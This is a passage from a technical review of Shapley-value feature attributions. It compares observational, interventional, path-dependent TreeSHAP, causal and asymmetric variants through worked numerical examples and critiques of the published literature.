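Now let b₁ = 1, b₂ = 2, r = 0.8 and x = (1, 1), so the output is 3. The interventional attributions are 1 and 2. The observational ones come from these gains:

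| Feature | Gain when first | Gain when second | Observational attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6 | 3 − 2.8 = 0.2 | 1.4 |
| x₂ | 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 | 3 − 2.6 = 0.4 | 1.6 |

The feature with the smaller coefficient gains 0.4, and the other loses 0.4. As r approaches 1, both attributions approach 1.5. Chen and colleagues describe this pattern as correlation splitting the credit between features, but it depends on the sign of the correlation. With r = −0.8 and everything else the same, the observational attributions are 0.6 and 2.4, which are further apart than the interventional ones.

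### When the two expectations agree

If the missing features are independent of the known ones, learning the known values does not change the probabilities of the missing values, so the two weighted sums at the start are identical. If all the features are independent, this holds for every coalition, and the two expectations give the same attributions for every model and every input. Sundararajan and Najmi prove this as a lemma. In the linear example, both pairs of attributions are 1 and 2 when r is 0.

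The two approaches can give different values even when the features are uncorrelated. Suppose x₁ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and x₂ is the square of x₁. Their correlation is 0, but x₁ determines x₂. For the model x₁ + x₂ with x₁ = 1 known, the observational value is 1 + 1 = 2. The interventional value is 1 + 2/3, because the average of x₂ over the data is 2/3. Rozenfeld's statement that the two approaches agree for uncorrelated features is correct for jointly normal data, where zero correlation implies independence, but not in general.

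The attributions can also agree when the features are dependent, contrary to Sarpong and Commey's claim that the two expectations then always yield different Shapley values. In the linear model at x = (1, 2), the term b₂x₁ − b₁x₂ equals 2 − 2 = 0, so both methods give attributions of 1 and 4, whatever the correlation. With r = 0.8, the value functions still differ. For x₁ alone, the value is 2.6 under the observational expectation and 1 under the interventional one. For x₂ alone, the values are 5.6 and 4, respectively. Both observational values are higher by 1.6, which cancels out in the Shapley averages.

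Sundararajan and Najmi also show that observational attributions can come arbitrarily close to Baseline Shapley's if one can choose any data distribution. One way is to make the features independent and have each take its reference value with probability close to 1. Independence makes the interventional and observational expectations equal, and almost every randomly drawn reference then matches the chosen one.

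### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP, a widely used algorithm for calculating Shapley values for decision trees, does not compute either expectation exactly. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of splits on single features until they reach a leaf that holds the output. TreeSHAP has an interventional version, which uses background data, and a path-dependent version, which needs only the tree and the number of training examples that took each branch. At a split on a known feature, the path-dependent version follows the branch that matches the explained input. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by their numbers of training examples.

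Suppose two trees both reproduce the lender's scoring model, and the ten applicants are the training examples. One tree splits on income first and then on debt, while the other splits on debt first. The path-dependent results are:

| Tree | v({income}) | v({debt}) | Income's attribution | Debt's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 676 | 620 | 82 | 26 |
| Debt first | 640 | 668 | 40 | 68 |

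In the tree that splits on income first, when only income is known, the algorithm follows the branch with the five high-income applicants and uses their debts to weight the next split. This gives the observational value of 676. When only debt is known, the algorithm reaches the income split first and gives each branch half the weight, although most applicants with low debt have a high income. This gives the interventional value of 620. The order of a tree's splits therefore determines how it mixes the two expectations.

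Both trees compute the same score for any given applicant, yet path-dependent TreeSHAP gives most of the credit to income for one tree and to debt for the other. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves that path-dependent TreeSHAP fails implementation invariance in this way, while the interventional and observational expectations both satisfy it.

In their 2022 survey of algorithms, Chen and colleagues classify the path-dependent version as a biased estimate of the observational expectation. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) attributes the error to an implicit assumption that the features used in splits are independent of the others. Scott Lundberg, who helped develop the algorithm, told Sundararajan and Najmi that it assumes "the distribution generated by the tree". It is therefore an approximation at best, and its results should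 not be used in place of either expectation when features are correlated.

Users can easily get path-dependent values without choosing them. According to the SHAP documentation, the default for trees since version 0.47 is interventional if the user supplies background data and path-dependent otherwise. Leaving out that optional argument therefore changes which quantity SHAP computes. The shapiq library, which also computes Shapley-based explanations, uses the path-dependent version by default.

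### Who recommends which expectation

In 2019, Aas, Jullum and Løland kept Lundberg and Lee's observational definition of SHAP and looked for more accurate ways to compute it. Frye and co-workers also defended that definition in 2020. Rozenfeld recommends the interventional expectation, as do Janzing and colleagues. Janzing and colleagues credit Datta, Sen and Zick with the main ideas behind their argument, although Datta, Sen and Zick's 2016 method draws each missing feature separately.

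Sundararajan and Najmi criticise the observational expectation and propose Baseline Shapley, with random references as the alternative, though other researchers often list them as supporters of the interventional expectation. Chen and colleagues recommend both expectations, for different purposes.

Some recent papers report these positions backwards. Both Janzing and colleagues and Sundararajan and Najmi criticize the observational choice for giving credit to features that the model does not use, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) cites them for the claim that the interventional choice exaggerates the importance of correlated features. The method of Frye and co-workers is observational, because it estimates the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, but Sarpong and Commey describe it as computing the interventional quantity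 over realistic inputs only.

The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues defines both expectations correctly in its text, but a figure caption wrongly uses "marginal" for the method that keeps only the rows matching the known features. Because of such errors, the formula for v(S) is a safer guide than the name to what a paper computed.

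## The rule that an unused feature gets no credit

Suppose that changing a feature never changes a model's output, whatever values the other features take. It seems obvious that a faithful explanation should give this feature zero. Sundararajan and Najmi call this requirement Dummy, and Janzing and colleagues call it Sensitivity. The name "unused-feature rule" avoids confusion with Shapley's dummy axiom, which is about v and not f. The rule supports a simple argument for the interventional expectation:

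1. The explanation is meant to describe f.
2. An explanation that credits a feature f does not use misdescribes f.
3. Observational attributions can credit such a feature.
4. Interventional attributions never do.

If all four premises are true, the observational expectation can produce unfaithful explanations of a kind that the interventional expectation cannot.

The proof that interventional attributions obey the rule takes two lines. Let f not depend on feature i, let S be any coalition without i, and let "others" stand for the remaining features. Then

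$$v_{\mathrm{int}}(S\cup\{i\})=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,x_i,X_{\mathrm{others}})\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_i,X_{\mathrm{others}})\bigr]=v_{\mathrm{int}}(S).$$

Adding i therefore never changes the value of a coalition, and its Shapley value is zero.

The proof works because the other features have the same distribution on both sides. This is also true of Baseline Shapley, Quantitative Input Influence, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method, so they satisfy the rule too. The argument counts against the observational expectation, but it gives no reason to prefer the interventional one to these three methods.

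### Two identical features

Under the observational expectation, learning x_i can change the probabilities of the other features, and the proof fails. Janzing and colleagues show the consequence with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both features are 0 in half of the data and 1 in the other half, so they are always equal. For the input (1, 1), the coalition values are:

| Known features | Observational value | Interventional value |
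|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1/2 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

The values differ only when x₂ alone is known. In every row where x₂ is 1, x₁ is also 1, but overwriting x₂ with 1 does not change x₁ or the output.

Under the observational expectation, x₂ adds 1/2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so it receives 1/4, the same as x₁. Under the interventional expectation, x₁ receives 1/2 and x₂ receives 0. For the input (0, 0), the attributions have the same sizes, but the nonzero ones are negative.

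Observational attributions therefore depend on which unused features the analyst includes. If x₁ were the only feature in the explanation, it would receive the full 1/2. With nine identical copies alongside it, each of the ten features would receive 1/20, even though the model would be the same. Chen and colleagues observed this effect in a linear model that predicts five-year mortality, using data on 25,535 people from a US health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received an interventional attribution of zero but a nonzero observational attribution, which made the other features relatively less important.

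Observational attributions can break the rule even when every combination of feature values can occur. The two-feature example does not show this, and one could object that it is unfair, because f and a model that uses only x₂ give the same output for every input that occurs, as do the lender's original and income-only models. Take instead the earlier linear model with two standardised, jointly normal features, and let b₁ = 0, b₂ = 1 and r = 0.8, so that the output is x₂. For the input (2, 0.5), the output is 0.5, and the observational attributions are 0.8 for x₁ and −0.3 for x₂. The attribution for x₁ is larger than the whole output, although the model does not use x₁. The attribution for x₂ is negative because the expected value of x₂ given x₁ = 2 is 1.6, and the actual value is lower. Restricting attention to realistic inputs does not remove this problem, since x₁ makes no difference to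 the output on any of them.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two expectations in experiments with linear models. Some used simulated data in which one or more features had a coefficient of zero. Others used smartphone sensor data, with three randomly chosen measurements predicting a fourth. The interventional attributions were closer to the correct ones, especially for features with zero coefficients. However, the researchers defined the correct attribution as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the interventional formula for a linear model. The experiments therefore show how much the two expectations can differ but cannot establish which is right.

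### Why this breaks no Shapley axiom

The observational expectation violates the unused-feature rule but still satisfies Shapley's dummy axiom. As Janzing and colleagues point out, learning x₂ when x₁ is unknown raises the observational value from 1/2 to 1, so x₂ is not a dummy player in v, even though f does not depend on it.

Supporters of the observational expectation are therefore not contradicting the theory they rely on. Critics cannot derive the unused-feature rule from Shapley's theorem and have to defend it separately. Sundararajan and Najmi defend it with the example of a fairness analysis. Suppose a model must not use a certain feature, and it doesn't. If the explanation credits the feature anyway, the analyst may wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it.

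This example is convincing if credit means that the output depends on the feature, because crediting an unused feature is then false. But credit could also mean that the feature's value carries information about the output. In the two-feature example, knowing x₂ reveals the output, so the 1/4 is not an error under this meaning. Chen and colleagues argue that such credit can help detect a model that relies on proxies for a sensitive feature. The argument from unused features therefore depends on the assumption that people want to know which inputs f responds to.

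### Linearity, monotonicity and symmetry

Sundararajan and Najmi give further examples in which observational attributions lack a property that one would expect from the model. One concerns linearity, which requires the attributions for a sum of two models to equal the sum of their attributions. The explained input is (5, 5), which is very rare in the data:

| x₁ | x₂ | Probability | f₁ = x₂² | f₂ = x₁ | f₁ + f₂ |
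|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Almost 0 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| 1 | 1 | About 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | About 1/2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

They treat f₁ as a model whose only feature is x₂ and f₂ as a model whose only feature is x₁. The attribution of x₂ is then 25 − 2.5 = 22.5 for f₁ and 0 for f₂. In the combined model, knowing either feature identifies the input, so the two features split the difference of 30 − 3.5 = 26.5 equally, and x₂ receives 13.25 instead of 22.5.

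This is not really a separate failure, because the sums fail to match only when adding an unused feature changes the other attributions. Observational attributions are linear as long as the list of features stays the same. If both features are included in every explanation, x₂ receives 11.25 for f₁ and 2 for f₂, which add up to exactly 13.25. The mismatch still matters in practice for a model that averages many decision trees, each of which uses only a few features. Sundararajan and Najmi found large discrepancies with just two small trees. Interventional attributions add up correctly whether or not unused features are included, because an unused feature doesn't change the credit given to the others.

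Their example about monotonicity shows that even a feature the model uses can receive a misleading attribution. If the output never falls when a feature increases, then increasing that feature in the explained input should not lower its attribution. They call this demand monotonicity. Let f = 100x₁ + x₂, and let the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) be equally likely. The attributions of x₂ are:

| Explained input | Output | Observational attribution of x₂ | Interventional attribution of x₂ |
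|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100 | 16.1 | −0.7 |
| (1, 1) | 101 | −7.9 | 0.3 |

Increasing x₂ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 but lowers the observational attribution by 24. In these data, x₂ = 0 occurs only when x₁ = 1, so a low x₂ is a sign of a high output. A user could easily conclude that increasing x₂ lowers the output.

Interventional attributions cannot fail in this way. When feature i joins a coalition, its gain for a single reference input r is f with feature i at x_i minus f with feature i at r_i. Increasing x_i cannot lower the first output and does not affect the second, so the gain cannot fall. Averaging over references and orders preserves this property. It is less clear how often the observational failure matters, since Sundararajan and Najmi found no significant cases in their test of models that predict diabetes progression.

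Sundararajan and Najmi's complaint about symmetry applies to both expectations. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. If x₁ is 2 with probability 0.9 and x₂ is 2 with probability 0.5, the attributions for the input (2, 2) are 0.1 and 0.5. The attributions differ even though the model treats the two features identically and their values are equal. Baseline Shapley would give them equal credit if their reference values were also equal.

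Janzing and colleagues reply that this result makes sense. The attributions explain why the output differs from its average, and x₂ = 2 is further from its mean than x₁ = 2. A feature at its mean would contribute nothing. Their reply is persuasive because Baseline Shapley's symmetry also requires the two features to have equal reference values. For an average, the natural equivalent is that the two features have interchangeable distributions, and Sundararajan and Najmi note that random references preserve symmetry under that condition.

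### Zero attributions for features that the model uses

By the unused-feature rule, if a feature's exact interventional attribution is not zero, f must depend on that feature for some inputs. But f can still use a feature whose attribution is zero.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several possible meanings of "no importance". Three concern f alone: the output does not depend on the feature anywhere, it does not depend on the feature near the explained input, or its derivative with respect to the feature is zero at that input. For smooth functions, each implies the next, but not the reverse. An interventional attribution of zero does not establish even the third, which is the weakest.

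A feature that the model uses can also get zero credit. In a linear model, a borrower with an exactly average income receives an interventional attribution of zero for income, however heavily the model weights it. Comparing attributions between models can also mislead. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi with independent features, x₁ is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and the explained value is 2. The attribution of x₁ is about 0.03 for the model √x₁ + x₂ and 0 for x₁ + x₂, even though the second model responds more strongly to x₁ throughout this range.

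A feature's opposing effects can also cancel out. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022) gives the example of the model x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, with standardised features whose correlation is 0.3. For the input (1, −0.7), x₁ raises the expected output by 0.4 when it is added first and lowers it by 0.4 when it is added second, so its interventional attribution is zero. Yet with x₂ at −0.7, the output falls by 0.4 for each unit increase in x₁. Hiabu and colleagues recommend reporting a feature's main effect and its interactions separately.

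Analysts often try to avoid such accidents by averaging the absolute attributions over many inputs, and then discard features with low averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this is not safe either. It constructs data that lie on a ring and a function for which one feature's interventional attribution is zero at every point on the ring, even though the function's values there depend on that feature.

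A smaller example can be checked by hand. Here the data contain only the first four combinations, in equal proportions:

| x₁ | x₂ | Occurs in the data | Output | Interventional attribution of x₁ | Interventional attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 4 | 2 | 3/2 |
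| 2 | 0 | No | 4 | 2 | 3/2 |

The average output is 1/2. For the input (1, 0), knowing that x₁ = 1 raises it to 1, a gain of 1/2. If x₂ = 0 is known first, the interventional expectation combines it with all four values of x₁ in the data and averages the outputs 0, 1, 1 and 4 to get 1.5. Adding x₁ then lowers the value to 1, a loss of 1/2. The gain and the loss cancel, and the same happens for the other inputs in the data.

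In the data, x₁ alone determines the output, which is 1 when x₁ = 1 and 0 otherwise. Yet the interventional attributions are zero for x₁ and give all the credit to x₂, because of the two outputs of 4 that no real input produces. The observational attributions are 1/2 or −1/2 for x₁ and zero for x₂. Both zeros are misleading about f on all inputs, since f uses both features. But the observational attributions are clearly the better description of the four inputs that occur. An analyst who discarded x₁ because of its interventional attributions would lose the only feature that matters for the data.

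x₁ has non-zero attributions in the last two rows of the table, which suggests a remedy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature is safe to discard if its interventional attribution is zero for every combination of values that the features take separately, including combinations that never occur. They recommend shuffling each column of the data independently, then running KernelSHAP and averaging the results.

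Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove a guarantee for averages that are small but not zero. If a model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's average absolute attribution on the shuffled distribution is at most ε, then some function without that feature reproduces the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. This guarantee is weak for models with many features. With ten features and an average of 0.001, it allows a mean squared error of almost 0.1. It also applies only to the shuffled distribution. They say that better methods exist for selecting features, and that their aim was to give a common practice a sound basis.

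### What a non-zero attribution leaves open

A non-zero interventional attribution shows that f uses the feature somewhere, but not that the feature matters for the explained input. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a model that outputs x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0. All eight inputs are equally likely, so the features are independent and the interventional and observational expectations are equal.

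For the input (1, 0, 1), the values x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 guarantee an output of 0, whatever x₃ is. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the output. By this definition x₃ is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 1/8. When x₁ is unknown, learning that x₃ = 1 raises the expected output by 1/4, and the Shapley formula includes these gains.

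A relevant feature can also get zero credit. For the input (1, 1, 1), x₁ and x₂ together guarantee an output of 1, so x₁ is relevant, but its Shapley value is zero. Learning that x₁ = 1 raises the expected output by 1/4 if only x₂ is known and lowers it by 1/4 if only x₃ is known. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends these results to Boolean functions with any number of variables and proves that irrelevant features can receive more credit than relevant ones.

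Huang and Marques-Silva's examples show that an average over coalitions does not identify the features that guarantee an output. This is narrower than their own conclusion that Shapley values are inadequate for explanation. The examples do not violate the unused-feature rule, because the model does use x₃ when x₁ is 0. Someone who needs to know which features guarantee an output would do better to compute the minimal sets directly, although this can be very slow for complex models.

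The sign of an attribution also does not show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods with two properties. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the output and its average. Second, if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Interventional Shapley values have both properties.

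Their proof starts from any behaviour of the output near the explained value of a feature, such as a steady increase, and any number as the feature's attribution. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks, it contains a model with exactly that behaviour and attribution. In a model with one feature, for example, the attribution is f(x) minus the average output, so changing the outputs far from x changes the attribution without affecting f near x. In the worst case, therefore, no test that uses only the attribution can do better than random guessing at telling whether the output rises or falls with the feature.

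Worst cases might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether its attribution could be used to tell which way the output would move, or whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Interventional SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but none did well on images.

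The theorem does not cover the observational expectation, but Bilodeau and colleagues expect that a similar theorem would, so these results are not a reason to prefer it. Interventional attributions could also still be faithful in another sense, because they compare the explained input with the whole background data and do not predict the effects of small changes. For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model on many altered inputs. In one example with ten features and a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, whether changing the features by 5% can change the output by more than 1%.

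## The causal argument for the interventional expectation

The unused-feature argument assumes that people want to know which inputs f responds to. Janzing and colleagues treat this as a causal question about how the output would change if someone changed an input. They answer it with the interventional expectation, which depends on the difference between observing that a variable has a value and setting it to that value.

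### Seeing and setting

Drownings are more common when ice cream sales are high, because people swim and buy ice cream in hot weather. Someone who sees high sales should therefore expect more drownings, but raising sales would not cause more. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, use this example to warn that changing a model's input can change its prediction even if the same change in the world would have no effect on the outcome.

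The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "setting X to x" as do(X = x). The definition uses a structural causal model, in which a rule for each variable determines its value from its direct causes and random noise. Martin and Haufe (2026) explain in *cc-Shapley* that do(X = x) replaces the rule for X with the constant x and leaves every other rule unchanged. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, this deletes the arrows into X. The effects of X can still change, but X no longer carries information about its causes.

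Janzing and colleagues begin with a hidden variable Z that affects X₁, X₂ and X₃, which in turn all affect Y. Seeing that X₁ = x₁ tells us something about Z, and so about X₂ and X₃. The expected value of Y then changes partly because of those two variables. Setting X₁ tells us nothing about Z, so X₂ and X₃ keep their usual distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_1=x_1)]=\sum_{x_2,x_3}\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x_1,x_2,x_3]\,P(x_2,x_3).$$

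With P(x₂, x₃ | x₁) in place of P(x₂, x₃), the formula would give the expected value of Y after seeing x₁.

The formula for setting X₁ looks like the interventional expectation, but it is correct only for certain causal diagrams. If X₁ caused X₂, setting X₁ would also change X₂.

### From real attributes to program inputs

Janzing and colleagues avoid the need to know the diagram by considering interventions on the program instead of the world. Their argument has four steps:

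1. **Separate attributes from inputs.** An applicant's real income is an attribute, $\tilde X_1$. The number in the income field of the lender's program is an input, $X_1$. Normally the two are equal because the field copies the attribute.
2. **Treat the inputs as the causes of the output.** The program computes its output from the inputs and nothing else. Causes in the world may run the other way. A disease causes a test result, but in a diagnostic program the test result causes the prediction of disease.
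3. **Set the inputs in S.** The operation do(X_S = x_S) overwrites these inputs, which cuts their connection to the attributes.
4. **Leave the other inputs alone.** They still copy their attributes, and overwriting a field in a program does not change anyone's attributes. The other inputs therefore keep their usual joint distribution.

The result follows in one line:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\mathrm{rest}})]=v_{\mathrm{int}}(S).$$

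For the lender's ten applicants, do(income = high) means typing "high" into every income field, as in the earlier interventional calculation. The debt fields stay the same whether income affects debt, debt affects income, or something else affects both. The derivation needs no causal knowledge except that a program's inputs cause its output.

Sarpong and Commey write that causal uses of the interventional expectation implicitly assume that features can be changed independently. This is true of program inputs, since anyone can type any combination of numbers. But it does not settle whether an explanation should count the outputs for combinations that never occur.

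The derivation is correct and gives a reason to set inputs instead of conditioning on them. But it does not by itself single out the interventional expectation, because it leaves open what to compare the applicant with. Baseline Shapley also sets inputs, by replacing the missing features with those of a reference applicant. The interventional expectation follows if the aim is to explain why an output differs from the average output, and if the inputs outside S keep their natural joint distribution. Janzing and colleagues adopt both conditions.

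### Do observational values mix opposite causal stories?

Rozenfeld accepts this derivation and adds an argument that the observational expectation is unsound. To see how it works, let f = 2x₂, where the two features are standardised and jointly normal with correlation 0.8, and let the explained input be (1, 1). The observational value is 0 with nothing known, 1.6 with x₁ known, and 2 with x₂ or both known. The two orders give these gains:

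| Order | Gain for x₁ | Gain for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| x₂ first | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | **0.8** | **1.2** |

Rozenfeld observes that some causal attribution methods, which always add causes before their effects, would give the first row if x₁ caused x₂ and the second row if x₂ caused x₁. The observational Shapley values are the average of the two rows. He concludes that these values combine opposite assumptions about which variable causes the other, and that the observational expectation treats correlation as causation.

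The averaging identity cannot support this conclusion, because every two-player Shapley value is an average over two orders, whatever v is. For example, if Shapley values set the pay of two employees, each gets the average of what they would be paid if they arrived first and what they would be paid if they arrived second. This calculation does not assume that each employee's arrival causes the other's.

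A better version of the argument concerns the coalition values. If we read v({1}) as the expected output after someone changes x₁ in the world, the observational value of 1.6 is correct if x₁ causes x₂ and nothing else links them. For a model that uses both features, reading v({2}) the same way would require x₂ to cause x₁. The interventional values don't require reversing the causal direction, because each describes the same kind of change to the program's inputs.

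Even this version has an exception. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) prove that observational values are correct causal values if all the dependence between features comes from mutual interaction. Their example is obesity and sleep apnoea, each of which can worsen the other. Interpreting observational values causally therefore means assuming feedback among all dependent features, which is coherent but false for most data.

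Rozenfeld's argument thus counts against reading observational attributions as the effects of interventions, but it does not show that they are unsound for other purposes. Calculating that the average output among inputs with x₁ = 1 is 1.6 requires no assumptions about what causes what.

### Changing an input and changing the world

The difference between attributes and inputs also leads to two kinds of causal attribution. One describes the effect of overwriting an input, and the other describes the effect of changing the attribute itself, which may change other attributes before the program reads them. Heskes and colleagues call the second kind causal Shapley values and define v(S) as the expected output of f after setting the real-world attributes in S.

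Suppose that x₁ is the season, x₂ is the temperature, and f = 2x₂ predicts bicycle rentals. Typing a different season into the program does not change the prediction, because f does not use x₁, but a real change of season would change the temperature and so the prediction. Setting x₁ = 1 in the world raises the expected temperature to 0.8 and the expected output to 1.6. If x₂ is already 1, setting x₁ does not change the output. The causal Shapley value of x₁ is the average of these two effects, (1.6 + 0)/2 = 0.8.

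If x₂ causes x₁ instead, or if the two share a cause, setting x₁ leaves x₂ alone, and x₁ receives zero. The attributions of x₁ and x₂ under each causal structure are:

| Relation between the attributes | Interventional | Observational | Causal Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 0 and 2 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.8 and 1.2 |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 0 and 2 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0 and 2 |
| They share a cause | 0 and 2 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0 and 2 |
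| Each affects the other | 0 and 2 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.8 and 1.2 |

The first two methods give the same answer in every row because they use only f and the data distribution, which don't change between rows. In the first row, the observational and causal values match only because f ignores x₁. They differ for the model x₁ + 2x₂ from the earlier linear example, where the observational attributions were 1.4 and 1.6, but the causal ones are 1.8 and 1.2 if x₁ causes x₂.

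Heskes and colleagues say they choose not to distinguish between real features and model inputs, but this distinction makes their position compatible with that of Janzing and colleagues. Janzing and colleagues intervene on the model input $X_1$, while Heskes and colleagues intervene on the real feature $\tilde X_1$. The input has no effect on the output, but in the first row of the table the real feature does, so a causal Shapley value can break the unused-feature rule without being wrong.

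But causal Shapley values describe both f and the world. The season may receive credit because the model uses it or because it affects the weather. To separate these reasons, Heskes and colleagues divide each feature's gain into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in expected output from fixing the feature while the other missing features keep their distribution. The indirect effect comes from the change in that distribution caused by fixing the feature. An unused feature always has a direct effect of zero, so all of the season's 0.8 is indirect. The division does not recover the interventional attributions, since the direct effect of x₂ is 1.2 rather than 2.

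### What causal Shapley values require

To compute causal Shapley values, one draws the missing features in causal order, conditioning each on its causes but never on its effects. Any causes in S take their values from the explained input. This procedure requires causal knowledge that the data alone do not generally provide.

A complete causal diagram is rarely available, so Heskes and colleagues designed a method that works without one. The user sorts the features into groups, says which groups can affect which others, and says whether the remaining dependence within each group comes from a shared cause or from mutual interaction. With a single group, the method gives the interventional expectation if the dependence comes from a shared cause and the observational expectation if it comes from mutual interaction. Someone who wants world-level effects therefore makes a strong assumption about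 the world by choosing either expectation, whereas someone who wants input-level effects can use the interventional expectation without such an assumption.

Heskes and colleagues tested the method on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., using an ensemble of decision trees to predict rentals from the date, season and weather. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012. The temperature was about 13 °C on both days, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The interventional attributions were nearly the same for both days, and temperature accounted for most of each. The causal attributions differed, because 13 °C is cool for October but warm for December.

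Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanations more natural, citing psychological work in which people explain events by comparing them with what is normal. This evidence supports the explanations' plausibility more than their faithfulness. December is usually colder in Washington, and that would be just as true if f ignored the season. Heskes and colleagues say user studies should check whether causal Shapley values meet practitioners' needs.

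### Asymmetric Shapley values

Causal knowledge can also be used to restrict the orders in which features join a coalition. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) keep the observational expectation but average only over orders that place known causes before their effects. In the example with f = 2x₂, if x₁ causes x₂, only the order with x₁ first remains, so x₁ receives 1.6 and x₂ receives 0.4. The method satisfies every Shapley axiom except symmetry, which Frye and colleagues give up deliberately because it forces two equally informative features to share the credit even when one is known to cause the other. They also describe the reverse choice, which places effects before causes and so favours immediate causes over root causes.

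Asymmetric values can use whatever causal knowledge is available, even a single known cause. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) applies them to 845 patients with colorectal cancer, assuming only that genes can affect disease stage and not the reverse. With genes (G), disease stage (D) and one other feature (C), this leaves three of the six possible orders: GDC, GCD and CGD. Genes then receive credit for effects that pass through disease stage. A common alternative measures how much genes improve predictions once the stage is known, which can make genes look irrelevant.

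van de Wiel and colleagues argue that asymmetry does not fit well with the interventional expectation. The example shows why. As in any linear model, the interventional gains for f = 2x₂ are the same in both orders, so restricting the orders would move no credit to x₁.

Frye and colleagues tested their method on a neural network trained on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other features, then averaged the attributions over the data to divide the model's accuracy among the features. Sex had a fairly small share under the ordinary observational expectation but the largest share, roughly 3% of the accuracy, under the asymmetric version. The increase reflects how well sex predicts later features such as occupation and working hours. It does not show that the network responds more strongly to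 its sex input than the ordinary values suggest. Frye and colleagues distinguish their aim from that of Janzing and colleagues, who explain how the model itself makes predictions.

Asymmetric values have two weaknesses as causal attributions. First, they do not distinguish a shared cause from mutual interaction. If x₁ and x₂ share a cause, neither comes first, and the method gives the observational values of 0.8 and 1.2, even though changing x₁ would not affect the output. According to the documentation of the *shapr* (2025) software, users must supply a partial causal order for both asymmetric and causal Shapley values, but must specify shared causes only for causal Shapley values.

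The second weakness is that asymmetric Shapley values can change when a causal link with no strength is added. Heskes and colleagues show this with the XOR function, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. If all four input combinations are equally likely and the output is 1, each feature's Shapley value is 1/4. Adding an arrow from x₁ to x₂ with zero causal strength changes neither the model nor the data, but the asymmetric values become 0 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂. The causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 each.

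Restricting the orders can at least make the calculation easier. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) shows that, for some causal diagrams, asymmetric values can be calculated exactly in polynomial time even where ordinary SHAP values are #P-hard, which means they probably have no efficient exact algorithm. For other diagrams, it samples the permitted orders at random.

### Credit for causal links and paths

A feature can affect the output both directly and through other features. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore assigns credit to the arrows in a causal diagram instead of to the features. Its method, DAG-SHAP, sets the value that passes along one arrow without changing the feature's other arrows. It averages over the orders in which causes come before effects, then gives each feature the total credit of its outgoing arrows.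 It needs a complete causal diagram without cycles and a way to predict each feature from its causes.

In the DAG-SHAP example, x₂ equals x₁ plus random noise between 0 and 1, and the output is the larger of the two features. The explained input is (1, 2) and the baseline output is 0. Causal Shapley values give 0.75 to x₁ and 1.25 to x₂. DAG-SHAP gives 1.5 and 0.5, because it credits x₁ with the part of x₂ that it caused. Asymmetric Shapley values are also 1.5 and 0.5, so the example does not show a benefit from working with the arrows of the causal graph.

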